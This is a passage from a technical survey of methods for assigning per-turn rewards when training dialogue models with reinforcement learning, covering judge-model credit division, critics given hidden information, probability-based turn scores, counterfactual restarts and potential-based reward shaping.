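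Without the turn-level supervision, the model became much worse at choosing the appropriate type of support from eight options. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here gives each type equal weight, fell from 63.6 to 47.5. The whole training method depends on that supervision, so the drop doesn't isolate the value of the judge's scores. A model can also choose the expected type of support without helping the person. The counselling-trained annotators' preferences are more direct evidence of helpfulness. They preferred the full system in 48.5% of comparisons with GPT-4o, and preferred GPT-4o in 16.3%. But that result reflects the whole system, which also searches through possible replies before answering.

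Three other judge models scored the same conversations, and their scores showed similar trends from turn to turn. This makes it less likely that the trained model had learned one judge's quirks. But the judges might all share some preferences, which only human ratings of the same turns could reveal.

### People and judge models compared

Chen and colleagues' workers earned between $8.56 and $10.23 an hour, so a label that takes a minute costs 14 to 17 cents in wages. In a small run that Zou and colleagues measured, one call to the language-model judge used about 2,000 input tokens and six output tokens. At $2.50 per million input tokens, scores on four criteria cost about half a cent.

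Labeling every turn by hand would take too long at the scale of training. Tan and colleagues trained on about 3,000 tasks with four attempts at each. If an attempt takes ten turns, one pass through the data needs 120,000 labels, or 2,000 hours of human work at a minute per label. Training would also have to wait for new labels after every update, because the updated policy generates new conversations.

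**Consistency.** A judge model can apply the same instructions to every turn but may still miss differences that people notice. When Chen and colleagues asked models to pick the better of two turns, average accuracy ranged from 50% to 54% across the models, barely above guessing. The models dated from early 2025 and had to judge images as well as text, so current judges may do much better on text alone. Asking the models for reasons raised the average correlation with human turn scores for three of the six and lowered it for the other three, whereas written feedback had improved agreement between people on every quality for which the researchers reported it.

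**Bias.** The models also tended to favour replies in a particular position and to give whole conversations high scores. Zou and colleagues tried to prevent a preference for long replies by telling the judge to ignore length. They also limited replies to 25 words, which is probably the stronger safeguard because it leaves little difference in length to reward. People have biases too, but a trainer can spread the work across many raters, whereas a single judge model applies the same bias to every label.

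Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on human labels, using small models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. It agreed with people 75% of the time, more often than most of the much larger models that were given only instructions. Training on preferences between turns also captured human judgement better than training on preferences between whole conversations.

Accurate turn labels can still miss a failure that develops gradually. Chen and colleagues found conversations in which each reply looked plausible and scored well, while the assistant drifted from the user's request and left out crucial steps. Adding up the turn scores would give such a conversation a high total, even though the user never got what they wanted.

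## Dividing a whole-conversation score among its turns

Most conversations come without a label for each turn. The trainer has one score for the whole conversation, such as a customer's survey rating or whether a tutored student solved the problem. Several methods use a judge model or a trained network to estimate how much each turn contributed to that score.

### A judge that reads the finished conversation

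Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, trained a model for conversations in which two people want different things. Their test environment, SOTOPIA, gives each of two language models a character and a private goal, such as persuading a friend to share the only blanket on a cold camping night. When the conversation ends, GPT-4o scores from 0 to 10 how far a character achieved its goal. Training then works as follows:

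1. GPT-4o plays both characters in 100 scenarios, and each conversation gets a goal score, G.
2. GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and rates each of one character's turns from 0 (no effect on the goal) to 3 (a significant effect). Rescaling the rating gives the turn a share, A, between 0 and 1.
3. The label for the turn is r = G × A.
4. A reward model with 7 billion parameters learns to predict this label from the conversation up to and including that turn, without seeing what came later.
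5. The policy first learns to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. It then writes 16 replies to the same history, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.

Because the reward model predicts a turn's value from the history, step 5 doesn't require finishing the conversation for each of the 16 replies.

The instructions in step 2 are somewhat unclear about what a share measures. Under them, the judge should rate how critical a turn was to the result and ignore the turn's quality. Under separate guidance for the goal score, the judge should give low ratings when the other character reacts badly. A turn that nearly wrecked a negotiation could get a 3 under the first instruction and a 0 under the second.

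Multiplying by G also means that the method can separate good turns from bad ones only if the conversation's final score is above 0. In the flight conversation that ended with a reward of 0, the five useful turns and the turn with the wrong fee would all get a label of 0. With a final score of 2, a useful turn with a share of 0.9 would get a label of 1.8.

### Four ways to divide the score

Suppose a conversation scores 8 and the judge gives its three turns shares of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.7. Yu and colleagues compared four rules for turning these numbers into labels. The uniform rule gives every turn the full score. The singular rule gives the full score to the most critical turn and nothing to the others. The scaled rule divides each share by the sum of the shares, here 2.0, and multiplies the result by the score, so the labels add up to 8. The direct rule multiplies each share by the score, as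 in step 3.

| Rule | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Goal score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.61 |
| Singular | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.64 |
| Scaled | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.74 |
| Direct | 8.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 7.21 |

The goal scores come from 14 difficult scenarios with ten pairs of characters in each. Imitation alone scored 6.76, and only the direct rule scored higher. On the full set of 90 scenarios, imitation scored 7.80, the scaled rule 7.97 and the direct rule 8.11.

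The poor result for the uniform rule is surprising at first. A reward model trained on these labels learns to predict the final score from the history and the latest reply, and a perfect prediction of this kind would be an excellent guide to which reply is best. But most of the variation in final scores comes from the scenario and from the other turns. With a limited number of conversations, the model probably learned to recognise easy scenarios and very little about the differences between replies. (An appendix defines the uniform rule differently, as an equal split of 8/3, or 2.67, per turn. That version would also lower the label of every turn in a long conversation.)

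The scaled rule has a similar problem with length. Suppose the same conversation had three more turns, each with a share of 1.0, and still scored 8. The shares would then add up to 5.0, and the scaled label for the first turn would fall from 4.0 to 1.6, although nothing about that turn had changed. The direct label would still be 8.0. A reward model given only the history can't determine how many important turns will follow, so this difference adds noise to its labels.

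When Yu and colleagues rated turns on a 10-point scale instead of a 3-point one, the goal score fell from 6.74 to 6.44. Both scores are below that of imitation alone, and the 6.74 matches the result for the scaled rule rather than the direct one. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the best scale for a method that works.

### Labels made with hindsight

The largest difference came from how much of the conversation the judge could read. Yu and colleagues trained one reward model on labels from a judge that saw the whole conversation and another on labels from a judge that saw only the turns so far. Both reward models saw only the turns so far. The policy trained with whole-conversation labels reached 7.81, in a version that also used two scores besides the goal score. The policy trained with labels from the turns so far reached 6.69, slightly below imitation.

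Labels assigned with hindsight can help train a reward model that sees only the conversation so far. Training minimises the squared error of the model's predictions, so the model learns to predict the average label for similar replies in similar situations. Suppose asking a sleepless user about their bedtime reveals a night shift in 60% of conversations, where the question is labelled 0.9, and reveals nothing useful in the rest, where it is labelled 0.1. The reward model learns to give the question about 0.58, a fair estimate of its value before the user answers. A judge that reads only the history has to estimate this value without having seen any of the outcomes.

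The averaging also corrects a weakness of single hindsight labels. Zhang points out that an action can look bad afterwards even though it was the best choice given the information available at the time. For example, a sensible question may get a useless answer, and a judge reading only that finished conversation may mark the question down. Luck evens out over many conversations if the reward model is trained on enough similar cases.

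The labels didn't depend heavily on using GPT-4o as the judge. Labels from several families of language models correlated above 0.7 with each other. Four people also labelled every turn in 20 conversations, and their labels correlated at 0.72 to 0.93 with each other and at 0.64 to 0.77 with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o therefore divides credit roughly as people do, although people can also be wrong about why a conversation succeeded.

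### What people noticed

The best version also scored maintaining the relationship and gaining new information, in addition to the goal. The judge rated how much each turn contributed to all three, and the reward was the average of the rescaled ratings. This raised the goal score from 7.21 to 7.81. Labels for the relationship alone reached 7.24, as good as labels for the goal, which suggests that staying on good terms helps a lot in getting what one wants in these scenarios.

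Human ratings support the division of credit better than they support the extra scores. Two people rated each conversation, with 28 conversations from each version.

| Training method | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method without turn rewards | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Turn rewards for the goal | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Turn rewards for all three scores | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Replacing the earlier method with turn rewards for the goal raised both scores by nearly the same amount, 0.37 and 0.39. Adding the other two scores raised GPT-4o's score by another 0.60 but the human score by only 0.09. With 28 conversations, neither human difference is precise. Replies also grew from about 52 words to 77, and judge models often score longer replies higher. Four other judge models all scored the three-score version higher, by 0.56 to 0.90 points, so using a different judge model would not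 have revealed the gap between model and human scores.

Yu and colleagues also argue that their method does more than copy GPT-4o, because the trained model scored 7.17 with GPT-4o as its partner and GPT-4o itself scored 6.97. But they report 7.39 elsewhere for what appears to be the same test, so the 0.2-point gap between the two models could be due to chance.

### Dividing a rating into gains and losses

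The labels in *SOTOPIA-RL* can't fall below zero, so they can't mark a turn as harmful. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (Lee et al., 2025) allows negative labels. It uses 1,656 video calls between people, averaging about half an hour and 159 turns. After each call, each person rated how positive or negative they had felt during it.

Lee and colleagues gave a language model, o3-mini, the transcript and the listener's final rating. They told it to find the speaker's important turns and assign each one a positive, negative or zero score, so that the scores added up to the rating. If the rating is 6, for example, the model could give a warm story +5, a shared joke +3 and a tactless question −2. They then trained a small reward model to predict these scores from the text, and used it to train Llama 2 with PPO.

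A second version also described the listener's reactions. Software measured 17 features of each turn, including pitch, gaze, nodding, smiling and facial expression, and added them to the transcript in words. In one call, the speaker asked whether the listener had finished college. The text-only version gave the question a neutral or slightly positive score, since it showed interest. The version with reactions gave it a clearly negative score, perhaps because the listener looked uncomfortable.

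The predicted turn scores added up to nearly the right total, with a typical error of about 5 points, compared with 16 for a method that always predicts the average rating. This is weak evidence that the right turns got the credit, however, because splitting the rating equally among all the turns would also produce the right total. Lee and colleagues therefore also compared the average reward for turns that drew a positive expression from the listener with the average for turns that didn't. The difference was −0.001 for the text-only version, which evidently didn't capture how the listener looked, and 0.012 for the version with reactions.

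People still preferred both versions' replies in some respects. Crowd workers compared replies from several models and said which models they would want to talk to again. They chose untrained Llama 16% of the time, the text-only version 20% and the version with reactions 21%. An older method with a hand-designed formula for interpreting facial expressions got 23%, so the language model's main benefit is saving the design work. On a set of emotional-support conversations, the version with reactions got 40%, compared with 17% for untrained Llama, but the share of replies that people found sensible fell from 92% to 77%.

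Each result comes from a single training run. Lee and colleagues also warn that small changes to the prompt can alter the turn scores considerably, which makes the division hard to reproduce.

### A critic that knows the answer

A trainer can also learn turn scores by comparing whole conversations, without asking a judge to divide a score among the turns. *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue* (Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong, 2021) did this with conversations between tourists and an information clerk. It trained a network to score each turn so that the sum of the scores was higher for the better of two conversations. The aim was to stop a polite goodbye from counting as much in training as the turn that made the booking. When training used a tenth of the data, weighting the examples by these scores raised the share of conversations that answered all of the tourist's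 requests from 67% to 79%.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of comparison but gave the network information hidden from the policy. In its main task, an agent helps a simulated colleague write a Python function. The agent starts with a vague description and can ask questions for up to ten rounds. Only the simulated colleague can see the reference code. The reward is 1 if the final function passes all ten tests and 0 otherwise.

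The network that scores the turns, called the critic, also reads the reference code. Suppose the agent asks whether the function should ignore blank entries. The question is reasonable, but the conversation alone doesn't show how useful it is. If the reference code has a line that handles blank entries, the critic has good evidence that the question will matter. The agent never sees the code, so it still has to learn to ask.

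Training has two stages:

1. The critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other. It scores every turn, and the Bradley-Terry formula compares the two sums.
2. The policy writes 16 possible replies at each turn, and the critic ranks them. One reply from the top half and one from the bottom half form a training pair, which makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

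In stage 1, training on each pair of conversations reinforces every turn of the better one, including its mistakes. The resulting errors average out only over thousands of pairs. The critic can find the turns that matter more easily when it knows the answer.

| Training method | Functions that passed every test |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
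| Preferring better whole conversations | 34.4% |
| Turn critic without the reference code | 31.2% |
| Turn critic with the reference code | 40.4% |

Without the reference code, the turn critic did worse than comparing whole conversations, so access to the code accounts for the entire gain. The critic also did worse with 3,000 training conversations and pulled ahead only with more. Zhou and colleagues tried two alternatives that also had access to the code. A network that predicted the chance of success worked less well on new tasks, much like the uniform rule in *SOTOPIA-RL*. The other alternative was a judge model that compared replies, but their length and format easily skewed its comparisons.

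Most open-ended conversations have no reference code, but a simulated user may have a private goal or profile that a critic could use instead. In an emotional-support scenario, a critic given the user's hidden worry could identify the question most likely to bring it out. Real users don't come with such a profile, but the rest of a recorded conversation can reveal some of the same information.

### Credit from changes in probability

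The third route derives turn scores from a language model's own probabilities. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, start with two copies of the same model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed. The other trains on whole conversations and their final scores. The score for turn k is

$$R_k = \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{k,t} \mid \text{earlier text})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{k,t} \mid \text{earlier text})}$$

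Here y is a token of the turn, π_φ is the probability from the trained copy, π_ref is the probability from the reference, and β is a constant. A token adds β × log 2 if the trained copy assigns it twice the probability that the reference does, and subtracts the same amount if the trained copy assigns it half.

Training adds up the scores of all the turns, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and moves that number towards the conversation's final score. To do this, the trained copy has to raise the probability of wording from successful conversations and lower the probability of wording from failed ones. This training produces the turn scores as a by-product, so nobody has to label individual turns. The trained copy keeps learning from new conversations as the policy changes.

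These totals rise and fall with final scores, but the size of the relationship drifts during training. A second version fixes this by using the turn scores only to decide how to divide the final score R:

$$\tilde{R}_k = R \cdot \frac{e^{R_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\eta}}$$

Suppose three turns have scores of 1.2, 0.2 and −0.4, the conversation scored 0.8, and η is 1. The turns get rewards of 0.51, 0.19 and 0.10, which add up to 0.8. A small η gives nearly everything to the highest turn, as the singular rule does, and a large η divides the score almost equally. The third turn's negative score becomes a small positive reward, so this version also cannot mark a turn as harmful.

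Wang and colleagues tested both versions on a 3-billion-parameter model that talked to simulated users. The model tutored students who described a mathematics problem incompletely, helped people write documents, and questioned patients before diagnosing them. The table shows the results with GRPO. Documents are scored by their word overlap with a target text.

| How the final score reached the turns | Tutoring | Documents | Medical |
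|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Full score to every token | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Random division among turns | 26.6 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
| Division by a judge model | 30.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 |
| Probability changes, one score per token | 30.2 | 39.5 | 56.4 |
| Probability changes, summed for each turn | 26.4 | 44.6 | 67.6 |
| The same, with the final score divided | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

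On all three tasks, dividing the final score according to the turn sums worked better than giving every token the full score. Dividing the score randomly did no better than giving every token the full score, so the gain depends on which turns get the credit. Scoring each token separately did worst on the medical task. Wang and colleagues found that token scores fluctuated during training, even for words such as "with" and "please", while the ranking of turns stabilized early.

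Three experts also picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. The two versions of the probability method matched 47 and 48 of these 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a strong judge model, matched 58. The judge in the training comparison was a much weaker model with 14 billion parameters, chosen for its speed and cost, so it is unknown how a strong judge would have performed in training.

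*SWEET-RL* uses almost the same ratio of probabilities for its critic, but divides the sum by the number of tokens in the turn. Without this division, replies kept getting shorter and the success rate fell to 3.6%. Wang and colleagues use the undivided sum without such a collapse, perhaps because they train on new conversations throughout, whereas *SWEET-RL* ranks replies with a fixed critic. Reply length is worth monitoring with either method.

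### What credit for a turn means

Each of these methods produces a number for a turn, but the numbers answer different questions. A judge's share reflects how important a turn looks to a reader, while a ratio of probabilities reflects how often similar wording appears in successful conversations. A trainer usually wants to know something else: how much the result would have changed if the assistant had written a different reply. Zhang defines this as

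$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same state before the turn}\right]$$

where a is the actual turn, a′ is an alternative, and R is the final reward when the conversation continues in the same way after either one. The answer depends on the alternative. Asking a customer for an order number may be much better than saying nothing and slightly worse than looking the number up. It also depends on who continues the conversation, since a skilled assistant can recover from a mistake that a weak one can't.

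Even a large number of transcripts and final scores may not be enough to determine how to divide a score among turns. Zhang proves this with an abstract example that is easy to restate in terms of telephone support. Half the callers are upset, which the agent can hear but the transcript doesn't record. The agent apologises first to upset callers and goes straight to the refund with calm ones. Every call succeeds. The last two columns show what would have happened in two possible worlds if the agent had done the opposite.

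| Caller | What the agent did | Result | Opposite choice, world 1 | Opposite choice, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset | Apologised | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Calm | Went straight to the refund | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, the apology is worth 1 − 0 = 1 with upset callers and 1 − 1 = 0 with calm ones, for an average of +1/2. In world 2, upset callers would have been satisfied anyway, and an apology would have put off the calm ones. The apology is worth 0 with upset callers and −1 with calm ones, for an average of −1/2. The transcripts and results are identical in both worlds, so no judge, critic or formula can determine from them alone whether the apology helps or hurts.

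The example applies directly to recordings of people. In Lee and colleagues' video calls, each speaker could see the listener's face and adjust to it, but the text-only version of their method had no access to the face. The example applies less to conversations that the policy produced. A policy whose only input is the transcript can't respond to anything missing from it, so its random choice between two replies doesn't depend on the caller's hidden mood. With enough conversations that share the same history, comparing the two replies' average results would correctly show which is better. But long conversations almost never repeat word for word, so a trained critic has to compare similar histories, and a judge that reads one conversation makes no comparison.

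### Restarting from the same state

A stronger test is to run the alternative:

1. Save the complete state of the conversation just before the turn, including anything hidden about the user.
2. Continue from that state with the original reply, and record the final reward.
3. Return to the saved state and continue with a different reply, using the same policy and the same simulated user.
4. Repeat both continuations many times and compare the averages.

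Both sets share everything before the turn, including the caller's mood, so only the reply and its consequences can make the averages differ. Zhang shows that this difference is an unbiased estimate of Δ. In the telephone example, restarting a few calls with the opposite choice would distinguish the two worlds.

The test depends on restoring the state accurately, and feeding the transcript back to a simulated user may not restore a private goal or mood that the simulator had stored elsewhere. Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed. Like Lattimer and colleagues' branching method, the test works only with a simulated user.

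Two recent experiments restart conversations in different ways. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) neutralises one of the model's earlier turns at a time and has the model regenerate its later replies. It covers 237 conversations and 1,440 neutralised turns. The user's messages stay as recorded, which keeps the comparison simple but leaves out any effect a turn has by changing what the user writes next. For example, if a curt question made a customer angry, the customer's later messages stay angry even after the question is neutralised.

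*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) replaces one answer with a correct or an incorrect version and lets the rest of the conversation develop, including the simulated user's questions. An incorrect answer can damage later turns through the simulated user or through the system's memory, which carries information from turn to turn. To measure how much damage occurs through each, the paper varies separately which version the memory and the simulated user receive, and compares the four combinations.

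Labelling every turn by restarting takes too much computation. Running 20 continuations of each of the two replies at every turn of an eight-turn conversation would require 320 continuations. With a success rate near 50%, the estimate for a single turn would still have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. But a trainer can use restarts to check labels that take less computation. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which concerns teams of agents, points out that nobody can measure a critic's error without running some of the alternatives. Testing 100 turns would take 4,000 continuations and could show whether turns with high labels help more than turns with low ones.

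Yu and colleagues ran a simpler test of this kind. At each turn, the imitation policy wrote several replies, a reward model picked one, and the conversation continued from there. Final scores should rise above the 6.76 for imitation alone if the replies picked lead to better results. They rose to 7.20 with the scaled rule, 6.97 with the direct rule and 6.79 with the uniform rule. With the three-score reward model, which had produced the best policy in training, they rose only to 6.85. The scaled rule beat the direct rule here, but the direct rule had done better in training, and the gap of 0.23 is close to the 0.2 that could be chance. The evidence that dividing the score works better than giving every turn the whole score is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of dividing it.

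## Rewarding changes in the user's state

The simulated user needed to restart a conversation can also provide the reward. After each reply, the language model that plays the user updates a numerical record of how the user feels. A trainer can use the final record as an outcome reward, or the change after each reply as a per-turn reward.

### A simulated user with an emotion score

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a model to comfort simulated users. Each user has a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. For example, a user might ask for advice about a quarrel but really want someone to acknowledge that they were hurt. DeepSeek-V3 plays the user and takes three steps after every reply:

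1. It reasons about how the reply would make this user feel.
2. It updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 and writes down the thoughts behind the change.
3. It writes the user's next message to suit the new mood.

The conversation ends when the user's emotional goal is met, when the score falls to 0, or after ten turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100. If the score goes from 50 to 40, then 65, then 90, the reward is 0.9, and the reply that lowered the score to 40 gets no separate penalty. So although the simulator tracks the user's state at every turn, the policy trains on a graded outcome reward.

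The best version used PPO and had the model write a plan before each reply. It raised the average final score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 13.3 to 79.2, and cut the share of conversations that ended below 10 from 76% to 9%. On everyday chat, which the training scenarios didn't cover, the score rose from 37.8 to 62.1. DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, so some of the gain may be specific to its simulated users.

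Wang and colleagues call the reward verifiable because the simulator bases each score on written reasoning about the persona and goals of the user it plays. But, as with a judge model, there is no answer key to check that reasoning against, and another model could score the same reply differently.

They also trained with a stricter simulator, whose users revealed less about their feelings and accepted fewer of the model's approaches.

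| | Ordinary simulator | Stricter simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches that users accepted | 52.4% | 33.1% |
| Feelings and needs that users expressed | 78.6% | 63.6% |
| Final score with ordinary users, model plans first | 79.2 | 66.4 |
| Final score with ordinary users, no plan | 61.7 | 19.8 |
| Final score with strict users, model plans first | 59.6 | 44.7 |
| Final score with strict users, no plan | 47.7 | 25.9 |

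Training with strict users gave worse results even when the test users were strict too. Wang and colleagues suggest that reserved users give a weak model too little feedback to discover what works. Few conversations reached the point where practical suggestions would have been welcome, and the model that planned first became worse at making them. A binary reward similarly provides little signal when a model nearly always fails. The strict users were both more reserved and more resistant, so the experiment doesn't show which trait did more harm.

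Wang and colleagues also used the emotion score to see which kinds of reply helped. They sorted replies by strategy, such as praise or advice, and averaged the change in score that followed each kind. Early in training, nearly every strategy lowered the score, and advice lowered it by about 4 points. By the end of the best run, advice was raising it. They used the score changes only for analysis. A trainer can also use them as rewards, but a carelessly chosen reward can teach the policy something other than helping the user.

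### The shaping theorem

In a well-known failure of this kind, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). In a simplified version, every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever. Similarly, if a trainer rewarded every improvement in the user's mood but ignored every decline, a chat model could learn to repeatedly upset the user and then comfort them.

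Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The trainer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. A step from s to the next state s′ then earns its normal reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. In the bicycle example, suppose there is no discounting and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward earns an extra 3 and a step back loses an extra 3, so going forward and back costs 2, just as it did without shaping.

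To see why this works in general, consider a conversation that passes through three states after the start. The discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$$

Every term for a middle state appears twice with opposite signs, so the sum telescopes, leaving only the first and last states. For a conversation with T steps and ordinary rewards r, the total is

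$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[r_t + F(s_t, s_{t+1})\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, shaping changes the total reward by −Φ(s₀). The policy can't affect this amount, because s₀ precedes its first action. Likewise, from any later state s, shaping lowers the expected return of every available action by Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions and the gaps between them stay the same.

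The cancellation is pure arithmetic, so it doesn't require the potential to be accurate. A bad guess can slow learning down, but it can't change which policy is best. The theorem does have conditions:

- The discount factor in F has to match the one in the return.
- The potential can't depend on the action that the policy is about to choose. It can depend on everything that happened earlier, as *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves. Conversation needs this extension, because a user's mood depends on more than the latest message.
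- In a task that ends, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) must not depend on the policy's actions. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual way to ensure this is to give every final state a potential of zero. In a task that never ends, the term vanishes if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

The condition on final states is easy to break in conversation, because some users leave happy and others leave angry. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally subtracts the potential added by the step before. No step follows the last one, so the final state's potential stays in the return. Some trainers want this effect. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task with a reward only at the goal. If final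 potentials are zero, all attempts that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. Its method keeps the final potentials, giving up the guarantee for faster learning.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other form of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some task. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but a trainer has to show that separately.

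### Distance from the goal

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, an emotional-support method first released as *MAPO*, describe the user's state with three numbers. They measure the user's remaining need for understanding, for comfort, and for encouragement to act. After each reply, a judge model updates the three numbers, and a state of (0, 0, 0) means that the assistant has met every need. The distance from this goal is

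$$d = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2 + z^2}$$

Suppose a user starts at (−6, −8, 0), a distance of 10 from the goal. A reply that adds 3 to the second number reduces the distance to 7.8, while adding 3 to the first reduces it only to 8.5. Addressing the larger need therefore earns more. Adding 3 to the third number, which is already 0, increases the distance to 10.4, so pushing someone to act when they only want comfort counts as moving them away from the goal.

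The simplest reward would be the distance after each reply, with a minus sign so that closer is better. Zhang and colleagues use the change in distance instead:

$$r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t$$

The table compares the two for a conversation whose distance goes from 10 to 8, 9, 5 and 2. The returns have no discounting.

| Turn | Distance before | Distance after | Reward for distance | Its return | Reward for change | Its return |
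|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | −8 | −24 | +2 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | −9 | −16 | −1 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | −5 | −7 | +4 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | −2 | −2 | +3 | 3 |

Turn 4 gets the best score under the reward for distance, although turn 3 helped more. The user was already much closer to the goal by turn 4, so that reply gets credit for earlier progress. If the last reply had upset the user and moved the distance from 5 to 6, it would have scored −6, which is still better than the −8 for the first reply, even though the first reply helped. The reward for change depends only on how much the distance changes from one reply to the next, so it would give the bad last reply −1 and the helpful first reply +2.

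Adding up distances would also teach a policy to end conversations early if it can. A conversation that stops after the first turn has a total of −8, while one that continues until the user feels much better has a total of −24.

Zhang and colleagues tested both rewards on an 8-billion-parameter model, averaging three training runs. The untrained model scored 13.3 on EMPA, a set of 30 long emotional-support conversations. When training compared all the turns in a group with each other, the reward for distance raised the score only to 18.2, while the reward for change raised it to 38.5. When training compared only turns with the same number, such as all the third turns, the scores were much closer, at 31.5 for distance and 34.0 for change. This fits the explanation, because late turns have smaller distances than early ones whatever the quality of the replies, and comparing turns with the same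 number removes much of that difference.

### No new goal

Without discounting, the return from any turn is the distance before that turn minus the final distance. For example, the return from turn 2 is 8 − 2 = 6. The policy can no longer affect the distance before the turn, so it can raise the return only by reducing the final distance. Rewarding each change therefore adds no goal beyond leaving the user as close as possible to (0, 0, 0).

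The theorem gives the same result if the only reward besides shaping is an outcome reward of −d_T, the negative of the final distance. The potential is −d during the conversation and returns to zero at the end. Shaping then adds d_{t−1} − d_t at each turn before the last and d_{T−1} at the last turn, where the outcome reward subtracts d_T. The combined rewards are exactly the changes in distance. Without the outcome reward, every conversation that started at a distance of 10 would have a total reward of 10, and the policy could do nothing to raise it.

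Zhang and colleagues discount later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per turn but calculate the changes in distance without a discount. The terms therefore no longer cancel exactly, and the discount adds an incentive to help quickly. Suppose one conversation reduces the distance from 10 to 4 on the first turn and then makes no more progress, for a return of 6. Another makes no progress until turn 15, when the distance drops from 10 to 0. Its return from the first turn is 10 × 0.95¹⁴, or 4.9. The first conversation scores higher although its user ends up worse off. Favoring quick relief may be reasonable in emotional support, but it changes the goal.

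### Where credit for a turn comes from

The returns in the table don't show which reply made the user feel worse. That reply was turn 2, but its return of 6 is positive and higher than the 3 for turn 4. If the change in distance adds no new goal, it isn't obvious how it can help assign credit.

Rewarding changes can help partly because the distance before a turn works as a baseline. With only an outcome reward, every turn in the example has a return of −2. Rewarding the changes adds the distance before each turn to that turn's return. This distance doesn't depend on the reply that follows, so adding it can reduce noise without changing the average update. A reply to a very distressed user no longer gets a low return just because the user started the turn far from the goal. The noise falls only if the distance before a turn predicts the final distance well. If being one point closer before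 a turn typically means being less than half a point closer at the end, the adjustment adds more noise than it removes.

Using only a turn's own reward assigns credit more sharply, but it ignores the turn's effect on later ones. Turn 2 receives −1, yet it may have been a question about something painful, and the answer may have made the improvement of 4 at turn 3 possible. Or the question may have been tactless, and turn 3 repaired the damage. The turn's own reward penalises the question in both cases, while the return credits it in both.

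A better potential would reduce this conflict. If Φ were the average final result that the policy achieves from each state, then without discounting, the average change in Φ after a reply would equal that reply's advantage, and there would be no need to look at later turns. A painful but useful question would raise this potential immediately, even while it lowered the user's mood. Klassen similarly notes that learning becomes easy if the potential equals the return of the best possible policy. Ng and colleagues tested shaping on a grid where a move succeeded 80% of the time. They set the potential to minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps left. Mood is a much weaker predictor of how a conversation will end, so Zhang and colleagues use both the turn's own reward and the return in each update.

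Shaping has another benefit, but only for some algorithms. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on certain learners as setting their initial estimates of each action's value to the potential. These learners update each estimate partly from the estimate for the next state, so a good starting guess helps from the first step. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so it doesn't get this benefit.

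### Two states and three anchors

The simulator in *EIBench* tracks how upset the user is (a) and how willing the user is to trust and engage with the model (t). Both scores run from 0 to 100. Because they are separate, the simulator can represent a user who has calmed down but still doesn't trust the model.

In each of its 2,222 scenarios, the model has to comfort a user after a loss, repair trust after its own mistake, get to know a stranger, or stay firm but friendly while a user pushes for something it shouldn't give. After each reply, the simulator writes a short reflection, changes each state by up to 8 points (10 in extreme cases), and writes the user's next message in a tone that suits the new state. Its instructions are to avoid forgiving too quickly and to give less credit for a strategy the model has already used two or three times.

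Each scenario has three anchors for each state: where the user starts, a realistic good ending and a clear failure. Gemini-3.1-Pro proposes them using descriptions of what a user would do or say at each level, and a second model checks them. For a state with final value x, the score is

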